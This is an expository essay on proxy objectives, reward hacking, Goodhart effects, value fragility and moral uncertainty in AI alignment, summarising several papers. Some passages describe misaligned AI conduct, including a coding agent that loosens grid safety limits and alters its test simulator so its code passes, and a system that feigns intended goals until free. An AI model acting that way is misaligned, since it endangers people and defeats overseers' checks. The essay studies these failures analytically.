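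The obvious response is to put every important attribute into the objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, partly in response to Sven Neth's criticism that the earlier model considers only proxies with missing attributes. The paper assumes that the proxy rises with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates.

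In the factory, the proxy 1.01x₁ + x₂ counts both jobs and weights them almost equally, but it has no diminishing returns. So the controller maximises it by putting all ten workers on bottles, exactly as it would if the proxy left out maintenance.

Cross and colleagues' theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible states are bounded, optimising a proxy of this kind can reduce true value to η if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less. For a restaurant that trades customer satisfaction against the number of meals served, optimising one such proxy means giving up satisfaction entirely.

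The theorem establishes that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it does not give the probability of ending up with one. Counting every attribute also has a benefit, because the system then ends on the frontier, where no attribute can be improved without worsening another. How bad that outcome can be depends on the shape of the feasible region. It can be the worst of all feasible states only if the region contains a point such that every other point is better on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other. Cross and colleagues consider such regions unnatural.

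### Freezing the omitted features, or revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies that work in their model under further assumptions. One is for the system to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in true value. In the factory this is safe but useless, because keeping eight workers on maintenance leaves only the original two for bottles. It would help only if the controller could move workers between several jobs that the objective counts. It is also hard to tell a system to leave many things unchanged when nobody has listed them.

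The other remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this fails, because a system could destroy a great deal of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the next review, and the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces omitted attributes only to spend the resources on counted ones. At each review, people choose a proxy made up of the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the value of a little more of the attribute divided by the resources it takes. Any improvement in this proxy then increases true value, as long as the system stays close to where it was at the review.

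In the factory, bottles have the higher sensitivity until the workers are evenly split, so frequent reviews would stop the controller at the best plan, but infrequent ones might not. Suppose the controller can move four workers between reviews. With four workers on bottles, the owner correctly judges that more bottles would help, but by the next review eight workers are on bottles and true value has fallen from 3.2 to 2.8.

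Combining the remedies gives a stronger guarantee. If each new proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the system holds all the others fixed, the process converges to the best feasible state. Every version with reviews requires people to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those they leave out of the proxy. Reviews help when it is too hard to write everything into one objective, but not when nobody has noticed that an attribute matters. They also require that the system not interfere with them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which has its own theorem on how complex a safe objective must be, lists this work among proposals to limit optimisation.

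### Proxies that can never be gamed

This supervision would be unnecessary if we could find a proxy that was incomplete but safe to optimise to any degree. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise. It calls a proxy *unhackable* if it never scores one policy strictly higher than another when the first has strictly lower true value. Improving the score on an unhackable proxy therefore never lowers true value.

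In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the householder. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen, because whenever it scores one set of rooms above another, the first set is worth at least as much to the householder.

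The second proxy fails once the robot is allowed to act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time scores only 0.9, although its true value is 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens in environments with finitely many states and actions, if all randomised policies are allowed. Unless true value is the same for every policy, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as true value does. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of its *visit counts*, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other. With all randomised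 policies available, the system can always make a small change of that kind.

Considering only a finite set of policies helps, but considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic ones does not, because those sets still leave room for small steps in every direction. Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies exist for every true reward function when the set is finite, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward until two policies are about to swap places. The two are then tied, so the proxy ignores a distinction without reversing any.

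This can leave very little freedom. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues found that, for each ranking of these policies that a reward function can produce, a proxy can tie only one pair before it becomes trivial.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to systems that have the right reward but an inaccurate model of what their actions will do. On large sets of policies, such a system again ranks some pair in the wrong order, and here even a finite set does not guarantee that this can be avoided.

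These results cover far more environments than the omitted-features theorem, which, as Skalse and colleagues point out, applies only with diminishing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost. But they establish much less, because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the misranking is tiny or no training process would ever move from one policy to the other. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot's proxy giving a low score to a policy that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They conclude that developers have to limit the set of policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or avoid relying on optimising a reward.

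### Where to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used the same linear picture in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to work out when optimisation should stop. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward each increase fastest in some direction through it, and the angle between these directions measures the proxy's error. If the angle is zero, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically.

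Suppose a system optimises a proxy by moving across a flat, walled field. The proxy rises fastest due east, and true value rises fastest 30° north of east. Each metre the system moves east raises the proxy by 1 and true value by 0.87. When it meets a wall running 70° south of east, it must follow the wall to raise the proxy further. Each metre now raises the proxy by only 0.34 and lowers true value by 0.17. Before the system meets a wall, optimising the proxy always raises true value if the angle between their directions is below 90°. Afterwards, the effect depends on which way the wall deflects the system. Each further wall turns it further from the proxy's own direction, so harm becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

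A small angle between the proxy and the true objective makes a fall in true value less likely, but a severe fall is still possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an environment in which the proxy slightly rewards reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The policy with the highest average proxy reward stays in that state instead of going on to the goal.

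Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true reward rises and then falls as optimisation pressure increases. They used small artificial environments, including grids and random networks of states, with randomly generated rewards and proxies at various angles to those rewards. True reward fell, even if only slightly, in 19.3% of the experiments. The environments are too unlike real tasks for us to predict a failure rate from this figure, but the results show that the effect can occur without a specially designed example.

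Their early-stopping rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The system should stop before the next step if

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ · (size of the proxy's reward vector).

On the map the reward vector has size 1, so with a bound of 30° the system stops when a metre of travel gains less than 0.5 in reward. Travel along the wall gains only 0.34 per metre, so the system stops there. If the wall ran only 50° south of east, travel along it would gain 0.64 per metre, and the system would be right to continue because true value would still rise by 0.17 per metre.

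The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because the system does not know which side of the proxy the true direction lies on. If true value rose fastest 30° *south* of east, following the first wall would gain 0.77 per metre, and the rule would give up all of that gain. A policy that stops early can therefore earn less true reward than one that optimises the proxy fully.

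Setting the bound θ too high only makes the system stop sooner than necessary, but setting it too low can remove the protection entirely. With an assumed 15° instead of the correct 30°, the threshold on the map is 0.26, and the system follows the wall downhill. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data, or by asking experts to evaluate the true reward directly. But the angle depends on the reward for every state and action, including those that nobody has checked. If an omitted feature matters only in unfamiliar states, an estimate based on familiar ones will be too low, and the system may continue past the point where it should stop.

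## Where human judgements of value run out

In the examples so far, every option had a true value, and the difficulty was to build a proxy that matched it. For options far outside ordinary experience, people may have no considered standard for a proxy to match, or may hold several that conflict. An optimiser would then lack a reliable target even if it had a perfect copy of their judgements.

### Moral views that agree only on ordinary cases

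Two closely related measures can still rank different options first. Suppose grip strength and arm strength are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. Someone whose grip is 4 standard deviations above average has roughly the strongest grip among 32,000 people. That person's arm strength will on average be 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and about five of the 32,000 have stronger arms than that. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander used this pattern to explain disagreements about happiness and then about morality.

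Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Latin American countries come first when the question is about positive emotion, and African countries when it is about meaning. Yet nobody doubts that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from clear cases like these, where the components of happiness are all high or all low, so the cases don't show which component the word refers to. Two people can therefore learn different concepts and not notice until somebody asks them whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

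Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. A utilitarian, a religious believer and a defender of strict moral rules all condemn stealing from the poor and praise giving to charity. In his caricatures, the utilitarian's view leads to a universe full of rats on heroin, the believer's to an eternity of hymns inside giant jewelled cubes, and the rule defender's to libertarianism.

Alexander concedes that the comparison with strength breaks down here. The person with the strongest grip still has a very strong arm, whereas a believer would regard a universe of euphoric nerve tissue as an abomination. He compares moral views instead to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a track through the centre and end in opposite suburbs. Maximising one moral view would give a nearly ideal result by another if the views diverged only as grip and arm strength do. If they diverge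 like the train lines, the result is extremal failure, and agreement on ordinary cases does not predict agreement on others.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that meaning and positive emotion conflict in ordinary lives too, because the most meaningful lives are constant struggles against adversity. The essay overstates the conflict when it claims that every gain in one brings an equal loss in the other, since the prisoner probably has little of either. But even a weaker conflict would mean that the two agree across a smaller range of lives than Alexander supposes.

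### Designing a population

Suppose a system can design a new population, including what its members feel and what they want. A hedonist holds that a life is as good as the pleasure in it. On a preference-based view, a life is good to the extent that the person gets what they want. On a third view, knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. In the illustrative scores below, an ordinary good life gets 7 on each view.

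| Population | Pleasure | Satisfied preferences | Knowledge, friendship, achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people with hard lives | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary people with good lives | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Euphoric people who long for a freedom they never get | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| People who feel nothing, and who want only to sort gravel and do so | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Euphoric people who want only to stay euphoric | 100 | 100 | 0 |

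All three views rank the first two populations the same way, because people mostly enjoy getting what they want and mostly want knowledge and friends. Those populations therefore can't help anyone choose between the views. An engineer who can set feelings and wants separately breaks those links. The third population is then excellent according to hedonism and terrible according to the preference-based view, and the fourth is the reverse.

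Agreement between moral views is evidence of safety only if the views together include everything that matters. A cautious designer who accepted only populations that both the hedonist and the preference-based view rate highly would accept the last population. It gets top ratings from both, but is the worst of the five on the third view. The Bayesian remedy had the same gap, because it could not protect anything that all the candidate objectives omitted.

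The conflict can also occur within one person. Alexander describes his own morality as something like following all the train lines at once. This works until the lines separate, and then every destination seems repugnant because each is far from one of the others. He doubts that describing people's existing morality more exactly would solve the problem, since any moral rule, followed far enough, departs from much of what people mean by morality.

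### Concepts that stop applying

*Model splintering* is Armstrong's term for what happens when the concepts in a model lose their usual meaning in new conditions. He illustrates it in *Beyond the human training distribution* with an AI system that runs a company. Its designers have used examples of good and bad business decisions to train it to maximise the share price. Armstrong assumes they have already prevented the obvious failures, such as the system hacking the stock ticker.

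The system switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting, having planned everything that follows. The public is hostile, the government bans further production and the company closes. The shareholders now own the only such bears in existence. The bears listen supportively and manage their owners' social media accounts skilfully, so the owners gain popularity and status.

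Two concepts splinter in this story. The first is the share price, which used to indicate how well the shareholders were doing but is now zero while they prosper. This is surprising but raises no new moral question, because someone can try to estimate what the bears are worth to their owners and compare it with the lost investment. The second is the set of categories people use to judge how to treat a living thing. The bears are somewhat like pets, somewhat like servants and somewhat like human tissue, and each comparison suggests a different way to treat them. Armstrong says he would need to think and learn more, and could end up on either side.

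He describes human values as "under- (but not un-)defined" in such cases. People do extend their values to new situations, and the results are rarely plainly absurd. Hardly anyone concludes, for example, that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do. But their answer may depend on which analogy came to mind first or on how the situation was presented to them.

A measure can splinter under a change as ordinary as population growth. Suppose an index of social welfare adds people's total wellbeing to 1,000 times their average wellbeing. In a town of 1,000 people, the two terms are equal. If technology allows the town to grow to a million, the average term makes up only 0.1% of the index and has practically no influence on what an optimiser does. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley raises this difficulty for any fixed exchange rate between total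 and average wellbeing.

Confining a system to familiar options does not remove every unfamiliar question of value, because the system may foresee strange side effects of even a mostly ordinary plan. In Armstrong's example, the cheapest company it could found might employ somebody who will spend the salary on making the bears at home. The system could hire someone else at a higher cost, but it needs some view about the bears to decide whether the extra cost is worth paying. Armstrong infers that a superintelligent system must learn to extend moral values much as humans do. Limiting the options it chooses would still make such questions fewer and smaller.

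### A hidden fact, or no fact yet

There are two ways to understand people's uncertainty about the bears. There may be a fact about whether creating them is wrong that our moral theories have so far missed. Or there may be no determinate fact, because people's values don't settle the question, however carefully people reflect on them.

If there is a fact, a designer can treat the case like any other uncertainty. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 60% chance that creating a contented servant is harmless, which would make the plan worth +10, and a 40% chance that it is a grave wrong, which would make the plan worth −30. The expected value is −6, so the system should not make the bears. If later moral argument raises the chance that it is harmless to 90%, the expected value becomes +6 and the system may go ahead. The limit on optimisation is then temporary and moves as people learn. A large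 enough potential benefit could even justify taking a risk beyond that limit.

If there is no moral fact, the figures of 60% and 40% might describe how many people would approve, but they cannot be probabilities of being right. Further discussion could create the verdict rather than discover it, so an optimiser that scores plans by people's eventual approval can raise its score by making sure they think of pets before servants. If there were a moral fact, we could at least say that the resulting verdict was mistaken. Without one, designers need a separate rule against steering how people make up their minds.

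Alexander says diverging moral views are a problem only for people like himself, who believe morality depends on what humans mean by it. Anyone who believes in independent moral facts, he says, can simply do what is right. But a designer would still have to find out what those facts are, mostly from ordinary cases on which the rival theories agree.

Population ethics gives the strongest reason to doubt that people's judgements determine a complete ranking of outcomes. Eckersley uses results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One of them shows that no complete ranking can satisfy four conditions that many people find compelling. The following populations illustrate the conflict between these conditions.

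- P1 has 1,000 people with a welfare of 100.
- P2 has the same 1,000 people at 101, plus a million others whose lives are barely worth living, at 1.
- P3 has 1,001,000 people, all at 2.
- P4 has 1,001,000 people, all at 3.

P2 is no worse than P1, because everybody in P1 gains and the additional people have lives worth living. P3 is at least as good as P2, because it removes a vast inequality and raises the total. P4 is better than P3, because everyone is better off. But if we believe that some excellent lives are worth at least as much as any number of barely tolerable ones, then P1 is at least as good as P4, and together these judgements imply that P4 is better than itself.

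Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the conditions, usually the last. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a high-stakes system while people disagree about which condition to give up. Learning the ranking from human feedback does not avoid the problem, because the people who give the feedback hold the conflicting judgements, and a learned objective that ranks every outcome must still violate at least one of them.

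He proposes that such systems use objectives with explicit uncertainty, in one of two forms that roughly match the two readings of the bears. One form, a probability distribution over complete rankings, suits a hidden fact. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 25% or more. A system that claims to be 95% sure of each judgement is therefore incoherent. In general, at least one judgement in a cycle of k has a probability of violation of 1/k or more.

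When there is no fact about which of two options is better, a *partial order* suits the case, because it is a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons in the cycle must remain open. If we leave open only whether P1 is at least as good as P4, the other three judgements still imply that P4 is better.

A natural limit on optimisation under a partial order is to make only changes that are improvements on every acceptable ranking. A looser rule, which allows any change that is not definitely worse, can do harm in stages. Suppose plans have one score for pleasure and another for satisfied preferences, and nothing determines how to weigh the two. A system moves from a plan scoring (8, 4) to one scoring (4, 8), and then to one scoring (7, 3). Neither move is definitely for the worse, yet the final plan is worse than the original on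 both scores. The stricter rule prevents this, but it permits no change when every available one involves an open comparison. Eckersley lists other responses, such as doing nothing, choosing at random, consulting people or searching for a clearly better option, and considers none of them ideal.

### The claim that value is fragile

Even if human values determine what a good future would be, a system might still need to copy them very exactly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality.

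Yudkowsky supports the claim with cases in which a mind has almost all human values but lacks one. A mind that lacks boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the right feelings but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it enjoys a sense of discovery without discovering anything. A third values everything except conscious experience and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, although he is unsure whether this is possible. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value.

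Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent mind would see endless repetition as pointless only if it already valued novelty for its own sake. For most goals, the efficient course is to explore for a while and then keep repeating the best option found. He attributes the human dislike of repetition to our particular evolutionary history and thinks most possible minds would not share it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* that these cases involve quite specific omissions, while Yudkowsky sometimes claims more broadly that almost any small change to a correct specification of value ruins the result once something optimises it hard enough. Carlsmith finds the nearest thing to a formal argument for the broader claim in extremal failure. An extreme optimiser searches a vast set of options. If two objectives are uncorrelated across that set, we learn nothing about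 an outcome's true value from knowing that it is the best possible by the wrong objective, and we should expect it to be as valuable as a random arrangement of matter.

Carlsmith does not regard this as a proof, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The conclusion also depends on how good a random arrangement of matter is. People who want a flourishing civilisation would find almost nothing they value in it, but a negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering, might be content with a universe of lifeless rock.

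### Do human values survive the same test?

The argument sets no minimum for how much two sets of values must differ before it applies, so Carlsmith asks whether most humans' values would also fail by one another's standards. Some of his friends would accept endless repetition of an ideal experience, or a life inside a machine that produces ideal experiences. If they still held these views after careful reflection, their perfect future would be nearly worthless to Yudkowsky. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might define it slightly differently, and each would then see the others' ideal universe as a waste.

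People usually hope that those who reflected carefully would converge on similar values. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Pessimists about AI often say that an AI system's goals will consist of conflicting impulses, and that it could resolve the conflicts in many different ways because reality doesn't correct a mistaken value as it corrects a mistaken prediction. Carlsmith notes that both points also apply to humans. Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that each person should distrust everyone else, and eventually their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might alter their values slightly.

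Carlsmith does not accept that limit. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than an AI system that filled the universe with paperclips. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, he treats the appropriate degree of mistrust in each case as open to debate. His analysis shows that the argument holds only if a small difference in values persists after reflection and something then optimises one set of values to an extreme, with no one able to stop it. The argument would also be weaker if the values were easily satisfied, because an agent that wants only a limited amount of something can leave the rest to others.

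People who disagree about values already live together fairly well, and Carlsmith attributes this partly to checks and balances that prevent anyone from optimising the whole world. He therefore thinks the danger comes partly from concentrated power. But spreading power among many agents is not enough. If one AI system optimises for paperclips, another for staples and a third for drawing pins, a stable balance of power between them gives humans nothing they care about.

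One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that the fear of other agents' values is too broad. If every powerful newcomer with different values made each of us worse off, ordinary population growth would too, yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. The comparison is reassuring only if the newcomers trade with existing people and respect their laws. That reader accepts that a coalition of AI systems hostile to humans would be different.

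### How small is a small difference?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same differences between people. Human values cover a range, and even one person might arrive at different values depending on how their reflection happened to go. If an AI system's values fell within that range, the future it chose should be no worse in expectation than one that some other human chose. Grace therefore thinks the important question is how close an AI system's values have to be to human values, and nobody knows the answer.

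She argues that *Value is Fragile* shows only that value does not survive the complete removal of a component. By the same standard, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. Someone writing down human values from memory could likewise forget boredom, but she expects a system that learns from large amounts of data to make smaller and less damaging errors.

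In a simple model, the value lost to optimisation depends heavily on the type of error in the proxy. Suppose the value of a future is the geometric average of the resources that go to ten things people care about, so the value is zero if any of them gets nothing. The best plan gives each a tenth of the resources. If the proxy has the same form but gives one of the ten half its proper weight, an optimiser still achieves 98% of the best possible value. It achieves 56% if that weight is a thousandth of what it should be, and nothing if the weight is zero, because that thing then gets no resources.

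So far the model supports both Yudkowsky on omissions and Grace on small errors of weight. But a proxy that adds up the ten amounts fails as it did in the bottle factory. If one weight is 1% too high, an optimiser gives everything to that one thing and the future is again worthless, even though the two formulas rank many ordinary plans alike. Whether a difference in values is small enough to be harmless therefore depends on what the optimiser will do with it, which a low error on familiar cases does not establish.

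This also limits the analogy with faces. An image generator that succeeds in producing typical faces has learned what typical faces look like. A maximiser would instead search for the image that scores highest on a learned measure of "faceness", which is a much harder test of that measure. The analogy is therefore more reassuring for a system that imitates human choices than for one that searches for the highest-valued future.

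Grace allows for a worse case, in which training produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own. Its values could then be arbitrarily far from human ones. Jenner (2022) and a co-author reply that existing work already answers the objections on Grace's list, or that the objections disappear under a slightly different version of the argument for catastrophe. They think current alignment techniques are probably insufficient. If those techniques cannot bring a system's values anywhere near human ones, the danger remains even if value is not fragile.

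Also, her comparison with other humans is reassuring only if people would find most of one another's ideal futures acceptable. If Carlsmith's worry is correct and most people would find one another's ideal futures worthless, a future no worse than one a random person would impose could still be terrible.

### Would confinement preserve today's moral mistakes?

Several readers of Alexander's essay concluded that if your moral theory starts to recommend destroying the universe or drugging the whole population, you should stay with actions that several moral views approve. One objection is that present agreement may be wrong. In 1700 most governments permitted slavery, and a system confined to policies they found uncontroversial would have helped run slave plantations more efficiently.

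Evolutionary debunking arguments would overturn far more than a single practice. They start from the claim that natural selection shaped our moral beliefs for survival and reproduction, whether or not those beliefs were true, and conclude that many of them are unjustified. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad observe that such arguments imply that human values should be drastically revised. They propose using the arguments to test approaches to alignment, since an approach that cannot handle them is incomplete, and a system that becomes misaligned on encountering them is probably vulnerable to other failures. A strictly confined system would not abandon human values because of a clever argument, but for the same reason it could not act on a sound one until people had accepted it.

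A limit on what a machine may do by itself need not limit what people may come to believe. Yudkowsky expects a good future to be vastly unlike the present. He argues that people abandon an old moral rule on the basis of some higher standard, which has to come from human minds. Opponents of slavery, for example, could appeal to sympathy and fairness, which their contemporaries already valued but applied inconsistently. As people corrected their views in this way, the supported region would grow and the system would follow.

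A powerful system can still slow that correction. Grace doubts that slight errors in values would be catastrophic, but mentions a conceivable case in which a system takes people's inaction as a wish to keep things as they are, and so crushes efforts at improvement. In a milder case, a system makes an unjust practice cheaper and more convenient, which gives more people a reason to defend it.

Suppose an undetected moral error does 1 unit of harm a year and people would take 50 years to correct it. A system that acted on its own moral conclusions would correct it at once, but with a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000 units. Waiting does 50 units of harm and acting does 100 on average, so confining the system is better. But if the confined system helps with existing practices and so delays the correction to 150 years, waiting does 150 units of harm and confinement is worse.

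The strength of this objection to confinement depends on how we understand moral uncertainty. If there are moral facts, the best available policy may be very different from anything people now approve of, and confinement could exclude it until they recognise it. If some moral questions have no determinate answer, current practice on them cannot be mistaken in the same sense, but confinement could still do harm by settling them through habit before the people affected have had a chance to decide.

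## Why a more capable optimiser can turn a safe objective into a dangerous one

A flawed objective does little harm while the system pursuing it is incompetent. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy illustrate this with a humanoid robot that sees through a camera and controls its own joints. If an untrained neural network runs the robot, it will fall over and lie there, whatever objective its makers had in mind. A superintelligent robot maximising a randomly chosen objective would do everything it could to reach the highest-scoring outcome, which might look nothing like the world we know.

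An invented example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the robot can run any of 1,000 control programs. With 990 of them it falls over, which is harmless and worth 0.5. Each of the other ten leads to a different outcome worth 0. A program picked at random has an expected value of 0.495. Suppose the robot's objective ranks the 11 possible outcomes in a random order. If the robot tries ten random programs and keeps the one it ranks highest, the expected value is still 0.48. With 100 tries it is 0.32, and with 1,000 it is 0.07. If the robot knows what every program does, it always gets its top-ranked outcome. That outcome has a 1 in 11 chance of being falling over, so the expected value is 0.05.

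The objective stays the same whether the optimiser is weak or strong. A weak one is safe because most programs are harmless, but a strong one can pick any outcome, however few programs lead to it.

### Two baselines and a threshold

Marklund and colleagues use this contrast to define catastrophe. In their model, an outcome is a complete record of what happens, such as everything a coding agent will ever observe. The environment determines the probability of each outcome under each policy. True value lies between −1 and 1 and is *consequentialist*, meaning that it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. A *deontological* objective evaluates the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do.

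The designer first fixes a proxy objective. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

Two baselines describe what happens without any information about what people value:

- V₀ is the best expected true value of a policy chosen in complete ignorance of both the environment and people's preferences. In the robot example it is 0.495.
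- V̄ is the best expected true value from giving a fully informed agent an objective that someone chose in the same ignorance. In the robot example it is 0.05.

A catastrophe is an expected true value below some threshold V†, which can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true value that the ignorantly chosen objective produces. For the robot, the threshold can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.495. "Catastrophe" therefore means doing clearly worse than an ignorant policy would, and need not involve any deaths. Far worse results are possible, for example from an agent that maximises the negative of true value.

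Marklund and colleagues give the practical example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent would struggle to get a single change accepted. The designers could patch this failure once they noticed it, but they could not list every possible failure in advance.

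### How much a safe objective has to contain

Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information about true value that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The number p measures *attainability*. For each outcome, we take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, and average this over the environments that the agent might face. The outcome with the largest average gives p. The other factor, D(a ‖ b), is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities a and b:

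D(a ‖ b) = a · log₂(a/b) + (1−a) · log₂((1−a)/(1−b)).

A special case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose there are a million doors with a vast number of outcomes behind each. One outcome in 100 is safe and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. One door will open, and the agent will take the outcome behind it that the proxy ranks highest. The designer does not know which door will open, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest behind most of them.

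Where 1 outcome in 100 is safe, it takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to point to a safe one. With a threshold of 0.5 the proxy needs to succeed behind only half of the doors, which lowers the minimum to

0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.3 bits per door.

A million doors therefore require about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is roughly the plain text of a short novel. A person who chooses between two responses supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them. That is a lot of work, but a large company could pay for it.

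### Is the requirement prohibitive?

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount of information needed is prohibitive, so they must have much more extreme values in mind. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

A value of D in the terabytes is hard to justify. On the paper's own interpretation, D grows with the number of bits needed to identify *some* safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are and not on how long each outcome's description is. If 1 record in 100 is safe, 6.6 bits are enough to pick one out of an agreed list, however large each record is. D also grows slowly as safe outcomes become rarer. Reducing the share of safe outcomes from 0.01 to one in a million raises D only from 2.3 bits to 9. For D to reach a terabyte, the share would have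 to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

Safe outcomes could be that rare. Suppose a record covers a million minutes, or about two years, and half of the possible contents of any minute are tolerable. If one intolerable minute ruins the whole record, only one record in 2 to the power of a million is safe. D is then about 500,000 bits, and a million doors require about 62 gigabytes. A short rule identifying the tolerable minutes would cover every record, but the theorem excludes such a rule by assuming that the true values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, learning that one blackout is bad provides no information about the next.

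Low attainability is easier to defend. If a record includes twenty coin flips that the agent can't control, the agent can't make any exact record more likely than about one in a million. A real record of prompts, data and test logs contains far more than twenty unpredictable events.

### When outcomes resemble one another

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is a limitation, and their second theorem relaxes it. They divide the outcomes into groups that the agent knows. Outcomes in the same group have the same true value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same except that p is now the chance of reaching a group.

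They argue that grouping is unlikely to help much. In an environment without randomness, similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group is no easier to attain than a single outcome, and p does not change.

The coin flips are a counterexample. Suppose people don't care how the coins land. Records that differ only in the flips then belong to the same group. Whichever pattern of flips occurs, the agent can reach some record in that group, so the group's attainability is 1 and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.3. The factor of a million remains only if the designer faces a million situations that differ in ways people care about, and a judgement about one situation never helps with another.

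Human values have more structure than this, and a reward model that learns from comparisons generalises to new cases to some extent. Marklund and colleagues leave such partial generalisation to future work. The other conditions also work against the designer. The proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what true value reveals, whereas real developers collect much of their data in the world where the system will act. Someone who knows which door will open needs to describe only that one, but this advantage shrinks as systems become more capable, because a stronger agent can find options its designers did not know existed.

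The theorem shows one way that greater capability can become dangerous, but it gives no usable estimate of how much information a proxy would need to make a real system safe. It sets only a lower bound on that information, so a proxy with enough bits to meet the bound can still fail.

### Some optimisation is better than none

The third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, concerns an agent that optimises only a little. This agent starts from a random choice among the best ignorant policies and maximises

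λ · (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from that random choice).

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows it concentrates on whatever the proxy ranks highest. Developers of language models use a similar penalty. By the theorem, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give an expected true value above V₀, provided only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

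The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of true value plus random noise. Suppose a designer can't tell apart two policies worth 0.4 and 0.6. A random choice between them is worth 0.5 on average. As λ rises from zero, expected true value initially rises at a rate of η times the variance of the two values. The variance is 0.01, so with η = 0.1 the rate is 0.001 per unit of λ. The noise doesn't affect this initial rate because it is equally likely to favour either policy.

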